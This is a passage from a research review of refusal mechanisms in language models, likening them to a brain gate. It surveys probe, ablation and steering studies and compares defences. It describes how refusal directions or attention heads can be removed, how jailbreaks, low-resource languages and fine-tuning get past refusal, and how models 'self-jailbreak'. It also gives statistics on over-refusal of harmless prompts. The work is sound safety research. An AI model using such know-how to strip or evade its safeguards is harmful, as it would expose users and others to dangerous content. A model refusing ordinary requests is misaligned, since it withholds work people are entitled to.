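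A model's activations can therefore predict the safety of its final answer better than its written reasoning can. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared a linear probe on activations with GPT-4.1 and with graduate students who read the reasoning traces. The probe predicted most accurately whether the final answer would be safe. After 20 sentences of reasoning, it could predict the safety of answers that came up to 50 sentences later.

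#### Where refusal weakens

Some reasoning models seem set to refuse but then answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it throughout the models' reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high during the reasoning and fell sharply at the template tokens that end it. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling some of them reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. These heads resemble the opposing heads in Sarvam-30B, although they act at the end of the reasoning.

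Yang and colleagues found the drop at the opposite end of the trace, at the first generated token. They measured activations along refusal directions taken from chat models of the same families. Both studies included DeepSeek's Llama-based and Qwen-based models, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. The two measures probably track different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so a high score during the reasoning could mean that the model has detected harm, not that it is about to refuse.

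The early drop may not be the whole cause of the harmful answers either. The drop, measured against the matching chat model, was about nine times as large in the Llama-based model as in the smaller Qwen-based one, yet adding the refusal direction at that token helped both considerably.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that reverse a refusal during their reasoning without the user trying to cause this. The models had been further trained on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. When asked separately, they still classified 95 to 99% of a set of harmful requests as unsafe, but during their reasoning they often explained the harm away and then complied. In one trace that the researchers followed sentence by sentence, the sentences that explained the harm away lowered a signal for perceived harm and raised a signal for compliance. Restoring the perceived-harm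 signal just after these sentences could bring refusals back. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate to over 95%.

### A gate that deliberation can reopen

A gate can act more than once. When a mouse reaches twice in quick succession, the nigral neurons that release the movement pause twice. If reasoning lowers a model's estimate of harm, a gate that depends on that estimate should open, and restoring the estimate should shut it again. Yong and Bach's steering result fits this pattern. Such a gate fails a strict test of precedence but can still control refusal without supplying the content of the answer.

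The written reasoning, rather than a separate gate, may determine whether the model refuses. A trace that concludes the model must refuse could lead to a refusal simply because that is the natural continuation, just as it is after "I cannot". *Beyond a Single Direction* separates the two influences in DeepSeek's Llama-based model. Steering against refusal reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original trace was kept, but 94% when the model also wrote a new trace under steering. With the new trace but no steering during the answer, 48% were still reversed. The text and the internal signal therefore both affect the outcome, and neither accounts for it alone.

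Whether a model passes the precedence test also depends on what counts as the reply. When a reasoning model begins its final answer, it has already processed its reasoning trace, much like the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B almost always gives the same outcome once its trace is complete, so it passes if the reply is only the final answer, but fails if the reply includes the reasoning. Sarvam-30B could also pass if only the final answer counts, because Kompella and Mahajan applied their push throughout generation and did not separate its effect on the reasoning from its effect on the answer.

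## Whether refusal works by disinhibition

A gate on answers could be shut by default, like the one in the basal ganglia, or open by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, refusals for lack of knowledge look like they come from a gate that is shut by default, while refusals of harmful requests look more like they come from one that is open by default.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

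Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, so its output was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. For Michael Jordan, the output was "Basketball".

To trace what led to each reply, the researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million interpretable features in place of Haiku's MLP neurons. They used it to form hypotheses about the circuit, then tested them by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

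In the circuit they describe, features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch on "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this effect. The "can't answer" features promote an apology, while features for sports promote the name of a sport. For Batkin, the model apologizes. For Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, so the model names the sport.

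The default probably comes from post-training. When Lindsey and colleagues left out the conversation format and gave Haiku only the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, it completed the sentence with pickleball.

Their interventions mostly support this account:

| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
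| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | Does not refuse |

The last result contradicts the simplest version of the circuit, in which an "unknown name" signal should bring the refusal back. The researchers also had to change the features much more than they vary on the original prompts, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the circuit may not be typical even of Haiku.

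Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Strengthening a feature for unfamiliar names made the 2B model refuse nearly every question about unknown people, films, cities and songs. Strengthening a feature for familiar names, which should let the model answer, reduced refusals only slightly. These changes were about twice the size of the activations themselves. Che and Li saw almost no effect when they kept a feature of this kind within its natural range.

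#### When the release misfires

The circuit also suggests why a model may invent an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own team, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently stopped Haiku from declining even though it could not recall one of his papers, so it gave a plausible guess.

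A model can also make the opposite error, failing to answer a question it can answer. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a case in which Haiku had to play a preschool student and give the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, although it answers correctly without that role. Features for speaking as a child strengthened the "I don't know" pathway, as did a feature for problems that are hard to solve. The hard-problem feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which Haiku did give while playing the preschooler. This is a single case, but in it the persona affected the reply through the "I don't know" pathway.

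### Harmful requests meet a brake

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals of this kind through three groups of features. Features for particular dangers, most of which are also active in ordinary text, excite general "harmful request" features, which in turn excite refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model about separate kinds of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

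Here a harm signal appears to trigger refusal in a model that would otherwise answer, whereas the "can't answer" circuit is on by default.

Arditi and colleagues' ablations can't show whether refusal is on by default or triggered by signs of harm, because removing the refusal signal would stop refusals either way. Silencing the substantia nigra likewise releases movements, even though it blocks them by default. Better evidence comes from testing what drives the refusal signal. Adding features for danger or fraud made Gemma-2-2B refuse harmless requests, as expected if signs of harm trigger refusal. If refusal were the default, some signal of harmlessness would have to suppress it before the model could answer a harmless request.

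Some features in Gemma-2-2B, some attention heads in Sarvam-30B and perhaps some of the weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted work against refusal, which hints that such a signal exists. But none of these experiments showed that a model refuses ordinary requests by default and answers them only when something suppresses the refusal. In Haiku, features for a conversation with an assistant contribute to the "harmful request" features, but evidently not enough to cause refusal by themselves.

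### Other models may answer by default

Two studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that Haiku's default is not universal, even for questions a model can't answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, which seems to answer unless a cue, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. The model refused 147 of 784 factual questions, all about events after its training data ends. It refused none of the obscure older questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. A sparse autoencoder contained features that marked refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general.

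The missing feature is weak evidence because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, but the pattern of refusals supports the same conclusion. The study suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default. It groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly. However, a sensitive brake could produce the same refusal rate as a default block.

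Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest score of any word that could begin an answer, *c*\*, with the highest score of any word that could begin an admission of ignorance, *a*\*:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time, and the margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions of the heads and MLP layers by depth, the early ones favoured answering even when the model went on to abstain. The total favoured abstaining only after about 80% of the layers.

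This timing suggests a late correction to a model that answers by default, but it does not rule out a default block. The contributions measure only direct effects on the first word, so they would not show any "can't answer" features that are active much earlier and affect that word only through later layers.

An odd result in the same study may point to a component that suppresses answers. Removing the components labelled "commitment-promoting" turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers, but only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. The labels depend on the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that adds 0 to the margin on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would therefore count as commitment-promoting, even though it only opposes answers. Removing it would make the model answer more often. Such a component might suppress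 answers by default until an answerable question turns it off, or it might become active only when a question is unanswerable.

### Comparison with the basal ganglia

Few researchers compare transformers with the basal ganglia, and those who do are not studying refusal. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on a memory task from neuroscience, in which it had to store some symbols, ignore others and later recall the stored ones. In the second layer, the trained model gave 86.8% of its attention to items marked for storage and 0.4% to items marked to be ignored. The researchers liken this to how the basal ganglia control what enters and leaves working memory.

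Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that a transformer resembles the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory, and that engineers should add a separate gate modelled on the basal ganglia. This argument is about how engineers design transformers, but training can still produce a gate that nobody designed, as Traylor and colleagues' model shows. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, use methods from brain mapping to group a model's features by function. They link failures to refuse with disrupted control of behaviour, but say their map does not imply biological equivalence.

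The following comparison of Haiku's circuit to the basal ganglia is an inference from Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, not a claim they make.

| Feature of a disinhibitory gate | Match in refusals for lack of knowledge | Match in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by default | Close in Haiku, absent in Qwen3-1.7B | Absent |
| Active release | Partial | Absent |
| Separate channels | Absent | Partial |
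| Multiplicative effect | Partial | Partial |
| Content from elsewhere | Close | Close |

#### Release without a second inhibition

Disinhibition takes two inhibitory steps. In Haiku, "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer" features, which is the first step. The second would require the "can't answer" features to inhibit the answer, but they mainly promote an apology, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the answer as "outvoted" rather than blocked. Recognising Jordan therefore removes a competing response. This has much the same effect as lifting a block, but it leaves open what would happen if the answer were strong enough to outweigh the apology while the "can't answer" features were still active.

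#### One release for many answers

Haiku seems to use the same "can't answer" features for many kinds of questions, and recognising Karpathy's name was enough to release an answer about his papers. This is more like the omnipause neurons, whose pause permits an eye movement in any direction, than the basal ganglia, which have a channel for each action.

There is some sign that models treat different courses of action separately when responding to harmful requests. The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), also preliminary, describes a "refuse and redirect" feature in Haiku. It is active when the model declines one thing and offers another, such as a template for a genuine invoice when the user wanted help with a fake one. However, nobody has shown that each course of action has its own gate.

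#### Where the content comes from

When Lindsey and colleagues got Haiku to answer a question about Batkin, it named a sport that their intervention had not specified. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B tested the same point with more questions. Just before the model's reply, the researcher shifted its activations away from refusal by 1.2 times their average size. The model then gave wrong answers to 77% of 30 questions it had previously refused, and correct answers to 93% of 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. The shift removed the refusal, but the content of the answers depended on what the model knew.

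Pushing Qwen's activations along this direction towards refusal, at 1.8 times the average size, made every reply to the questions it had answered correctly open with typical refusal words. However, 53% of those replies still gave the right answer. On questions it had got wrong, only 30% of the replies became actual refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave about the same rate. In this model, the direction therefore works much like a learned opening phrase and permits or blocks very little by itself.

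After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models, the models could write full answers to harmful requests, so the content of those answers also came from something other than that direction.

### How a transformer can multiply

A disinhibitory gate multiplies the strength of a command. Signals in a transformer's residual stream are only added together, so a stronger signal to answer can outweigh a refusal signal. But three operations inside the transformer's layers multiply signals.

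The first is attention. A head at position *i* computes a score *s* for each earlier position *j* by multiplying a query vector from *i* with a key vector from *j*. It turns the scores into weights, and uses them to scale the value vectors **v** that carry the content:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens. If a refusal signal lowers one token's attention score by 3, that token's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the head passes on about a tenth as much of its content, however large the value vector is.

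Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, also multiply in their MLP layers. Each hidden unit computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them:

$$\mathbf{h} = \phi(W_g\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_u\mathbf{x})$$

Here ϕ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Engineers call the first factor a gate because the unit passes nothing on when that factor is zero. A model could learn to use such units to block particular content, but the name doesn't imply a refusal gate.

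The third operation is normalisation. Before each layer, many models divide the activation by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. If an activation consists of an answer signal of 1 and a refusal signal of 1, its root mean square is 1 and neither signal changes. If the refusal signal grows to 7, the root mean square is 5 and the activation becomes (0.2, 1.4). The answer signal shrinks to a fifth of its size, although nothing was subtracted from it. But normalisation divides every other signal by the same factor, so it can't shrink the answer signal alone.

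#### Evidence of multiplication in refusal

The best evidence that refusal uses multiplication comes from the November *Circuits Updates*. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. With a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that mark a correct answer were still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so Haiku usually still represented which option was correct.

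The change was in the attention heads that normally fetch the right option. The "refuse and redirect" feature contributed to their queries and harm features contributed to their keys, and the product of these contributions lowered the attention score. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. The harmful statements did not affect the base model, so post-training probably created this mechanism or extended it to these questions.

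This is a multiplicative brake, but it blocks answers poorly because a head's attention weights always add up to one. Attention that left the right option had to go elsewhere, often to the wrong option, and Haiku then gave a false answer where a gate would have stopped the reply. The basal ganglia, by contrast, can hold back every action at once.

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar effect for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 made later heads attend less to the name, and these heads normally carry facts about it to the end of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' circuit diagrams could not have shown such effects, because their method holds the attention pattern fixed. Since the "can't answer" features also promote an apology directly, refusal for lack of knowledge probably involves both multiplication and addition.

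### Competition between forms of reply

Different ways of refusing compete for the next word. In one case, Haiku began to comply with a harmful request that it had not yet recognised, then stopped at the end of a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found one group of features that promoted "However" and another that suppressed "However" and promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I". This competition could occur after a gate has already determined that the model will refuse.

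A test in which refusing competes with answering would be more informative about the mechanism. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, both in open form and with four options. The models refused many of the open questions but almost never refused the versions that called for a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding the instruction to reply with one letter lowered the probability of its usual refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05, so the options alone were not responsible for the difference.

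Competition is a natural explanation, since the instruction makes one form of reply much stronger. To test this, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, the letter's probability was harder to reduce, and refusal did not return.

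The Llama result shows that the two replies compete for the first word, but so do any two words, because the probabilities must add up to one. Weakening the letters raises the probability of the other words, even if the refusal signal stays the same. To show that choosing a letter suppresses refusal itself, researchers would have to find that weakening the letters raises the refusal opening's score before the scores are converted to probabilities.

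The instruction also seems to act before the model chooses a letter. At layer 11 of Llama, the activations on frequently refused questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open form, but less than 0.04 in letter form, close to the value for harmless prompts. The correct letter became likely only at layers 15 to 18, so that choice can't have caused the weaker refusal signal. But an ordinary gate would also open if its input fell this far, so the effect of the format does not favour competition over a gate. Telling the two apart in the toy example required strengthening the answer while holding the harm signal fixed, and the letter instruction changes both.

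Another result from the same experiments is some evidence against competition. If answers had to outweigh refusal, models should refuse more often when they know the answer less well. But in multiple choice, the models chose the correct answer about as often for questions they refused in open form as for questions they never refused. Multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough measure of how strong a written answer would be, and the refused questions may have looked more harmful. Still, the result suggests that knowing the answer does little to release it when the request is harmful. For questions about people, Haiku's "known answer" features do help release the answer, much as a strongly supported movement helps open its own gate in the basal ganglia.

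## What a gate implies for robustness

If refusal is a gate, safety training leaves a model able to produce harmful content and only controls when that content gets out. Let *g* be the probability that the gate is shut on a harmful request, and *a* the probability that the model would give a harmful answer if the gate were open. A refusal does no harm, so the chance of a harmful reply is

$$(1-g)\,a$$

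With invented values of 0.99 for *g* and 0.8 for *a*, that chance is 0.8%. If the gate fails completely, the chance rises to 80%. Refusal should therefore be easy to remove. The gate would also be expected to fail when too little information reaches it, and to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. However, it gives developers one place to monitor and adjust refusal.

### Losing refusal and keeping the ability

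The ablations by Arditi and colleagues support the first prediction, since removing one direction ended most refusals and left general ability almost unchanged. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such refusal "fail-open" because a partial failure lets answers through. They examined six kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past refusal), and all six lowered activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. This drop is probably part of the reason the jailbreaks work, since removing the direction is enough to end refusal. It could also be partly an effect of their success, because any model that is about to answer may have a weak refusal signal.

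Labunets suggests that refusal depends so much on one direction because the refusals in safety training data often begin with the same few words, so each example changes the model in a similar way. Varying the openings can spread refusal over more directions, so that removing one direction prevents fewer refusals.

A competition would be just as easy to disable, so this weakness is not evidence for a gate.

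### Recognised in one language, answered in another

A gate can only act on the signals that reach it. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful prompts, using 18 languages and four forms of wording. They sorted the languages into four tiers, from those with the most training text to those with the least. The table gives the share of conditions in which each model mostly refused:

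| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These percentages appear to be shares of the 16 or 20 combinations of language and wording in each tier, not of prompts, so one combination changes a percentage by 5 or 6 points. The drop at the third tier is still large in every model.

In the first three tiers, linear probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts well (an AUROC of at least 0.85), even when the models mostly complied. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal is present but contributes too little along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the fourth tier, the probes performed close to chance on some languages, so in those languages the failure begins with the models not recognizing harm.

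The probes are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Each harmless prompt copies a harmful one except for the harmful phrase, so a probe could succeed by detecting certain words. Kompella and Mahajan's finding that harm directions are nearly parallel across languages is better evidence that a model can recognise harm in a language and still answer.

### Over-refusal

A gate that responds to alarming words will also block harmless requests that contain them. Strengthening its signal makes this worse. When Joad and colleagues steered models towards refusal, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as they increased the strength further.

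Over-refusal also depends on how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models by ordinary fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on replies that reason about safety first, and by preference optimisation. They measured harmful replies on StrongREJECT prompts and refusals on the harmless prompts of XSTest:

| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts refused |
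|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | With reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Preferences | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Fine-tuning | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | With reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Preferences | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | With reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Preferences | 3.8% | 32.0% |

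Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on both measures in all three models, so over-refusal isn't simply a consequence of making a model safer. On a second set of jailbreaks, Gemma with reasoning gave harmful replies to 38.6% of prompts, compared with 3.4% after preference optimisation, although it had seemed to do well on both of the original measures. The preference training used a different set of prompts, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

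### A place to monitor and adjust

A narrow signal is useful to developers too, because they can monitor it, as with the detector built on the harmfulness signal, or change its strength. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the preference-trained Gemma away from refusal, its refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, and harmful replies rose only slightly.

Llama was much harder to adjust than Gemma. Steering the fine-tuned version towards refusal cut its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and stronger steering cut it to zero. The same numerical setting may steer one model more strongly than another, so Llama's refusal signal isn't necessarily more entangled with its general ability. But developers can't assume that an adjustment that works in Gemma is safe in other models.

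### When two checks fail together

A developer who doubts that the gate is reliable can add a second check. The second check helps less the more often it fails on the same requests as the gate.

Suppose each check misses 5% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, both miss

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. Now suppose that 4% of requests defeat both checks because both depend on the same input, such as the model's own estimate of harm. Each check then misses another 1% of requests for reasons of its own. If those remaining failures are independent, both checks miss

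$$0.04 + 0.96 \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.96}\right)^2 \approx 0.0401,$$

or about 4%. The second check has lowered the failure rate only from 5% to 4%. A third check that used the same input could not bring it below 4%, but one that missed 5% of requests independently of the others would bring it down to 0.2%.

An attacker will look for requests that defeat both checks, so the two can fail together far more often under attack than on ordinary traffic. A refusal gate and a detector that both depend on the model's harmfulness signal would be a weak pair, because both would fail whenever the model failed to recognise harm.

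### Coupling harm to refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, directly tries to stop a model from answering requests it has recognised as harmful. The researchers first found that Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B recognise harm in a reply while writing it, even when they had not recognised it in the prompt. They therefore trained both models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, on harmful prompts and during harmful replies.

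For a harmful prompt, let *p* be the cosine between the activation and each direction. The training loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where *m* is a target value. If *m* were 0.3 and the two cosines were 0.35 and 0.1, the harmfulness term would be zero and the refusal term 0.2, so training would raise only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises positive values of either cosine. A similar loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply. Another term keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

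Neither part of the formula depends on the other, so the method trains both signals to be high on the same prompts without explicitly making harm cause refusal. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers and later layers.

| Model | Version | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% |
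| Llama-3.1 8B | Coupled | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on the same data | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Coupled | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Average scores on five tests of ability hardly changed. The coupled models clearly beat the fine-tuned ones, but the fine-tuned models had no term that protected harmless replies, which may explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

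Coupling the two signals helps little when a disguised request triggers neither. On such jailbreaks, harmful replies fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks designed with knowledge of the method. Coupling may also weaken monitoring, because a detector based on one signal is a less useful check on the other if the two rise and fall together.

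### Refusal that resumes partway through a reply

Qi and colleagues add training examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, so that refusal depends less on the opening of a reply. If the gate fails to close at the start, it can still close once the reply itself has made the harm obvious.

Coalson and Hong compared this training with other defences on five models, using the same six kinds of jailbreak. They optimised three of the six afresh against each defended model, which makes the test partly adaptive. Average harmful replies fell from about 28% to 11.1%, with very uneven results:

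| Model | Harmful replies | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% |

Three models became much safer but refused most of the harmless prompts. Gemma-2 9B barely changed. Only Qwen improved on both safety and over-refusal, so the method can work without heavy over-refusal, but not reliably.

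### Editing a restricted set of weights

Developers may want to change refusal for one kind of request and leave the rest alone. Kasliwal and colleagues used the refusal circuits they had found to decide which weights to edit. They trained one copy of the model to refuse a category of harmful prompts and another to comply, changing only the weights in the circuit (usually under 5% of the total). They then added the difference between the copies to the original weights:

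$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

The result is an ordinary model that needs no extra software while it runs. For requests related to crime, Llama-3.1 8B gave these results:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Steering on every prompt | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Steering only when a condition is met | 81.8% | 1.8% |
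| Weight editing without the restriction | 74.2% | 18.0% |
| Restricted weight editing | 75.0% | 1.4% |

The restriction made little difference to refusals of harmful prompts but removed nearly all of the over-refusal. Conditional steering did about as well overall, but it requires an intervention every time the model runs.

The edits worked less well in other categories and models. In the same Llama model, refusals of requests for legal opinions rose only from 4.4% to 28.2%, and refusals of health requests from 12.2% to 35.8%. In Gemma-2 9B, the crime edit raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.8% to 7.2%. The edits also affect refusal in other harmful categories, as the crime edit did with sexual requests. Because such an edit changes *g* but not *a*, there is no reason to expect it to survive tampering better than ordinary refusal does.

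### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering pretraining data lowers *a* instead, by preventing the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the safe ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

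The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored near chance on a demanding test of the removed knowledge that did not let them compare possible answers. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either.

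The protection has two limits. Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Undoing the filter also costs little in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

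#### Filtering at larger scales

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

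Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, some of which were trained on data filtered to exclude viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning even the largest model on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing.

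Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments on protein models. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

#### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

A model without dangerous knowledge might be unable to recognise dangerous questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of everyday questions. The document-filtered model refused everyday questions almost as often as medical ones.

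Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. Its refusals would then be more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals for lack of knowledge than like refusals of harmful requests. They would also be coarse. Probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a gate using the same information could block a whole field but would struggle to block only its dangerous part.

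### Classifiers outside the model

An external classifier is a gate by design. It checks the request or the reply and can block the exchange, but it contributes nothing to the answer. Because it is a separate program, developers can test, replace or recalibrate it without retraining the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's models. Its classifiers evaluate each reply in the context of the whole conversation, since a reply may look harmless alone. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that requires more computation. The system uses one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline that applies the full classifier to every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break the system, supports the claim of strong protection.

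The design also includes linear probes on the model's own activations. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe and an external classifier erred more independently than two external classifiers did. The numerical example depends on this kind of independence. The probe and the classifier evidently have different weaknesses, and together they could outperform the small external classifier alone with 100 times less computing.

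Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Open models have a more basic problem, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier.

### Strengthening the gate or limiting the answers

Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, so developers should control what models learn in the first place. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal can be robust if training gives it the right structure. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address different threats. Coalson and Hong mainly defend against prompts, which cannot change the model's weights. Filtering training data defends against people who can change the weights, whom even a strong gate would only delay.

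A developer who relies on the gate keeps the model's full usefulness. The model can help a virologist with requests it would refuse from a stranger, and the developer can change the rules after release. But the model's underlying ability, *a*, stays high, so every failure of the gate exposes all of it.

Relying on limited ability means giving up legitimate uses of the same knowledge, and it is hard to reverse because that requires pretraining a new model. It also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. No filter could remove the ability to write a defamatory article without removing much of the ability to write articles. Orgad and colleagues tried to address such harms after training by pruning production weights, but much of the ability came back with a little fine-tuning.

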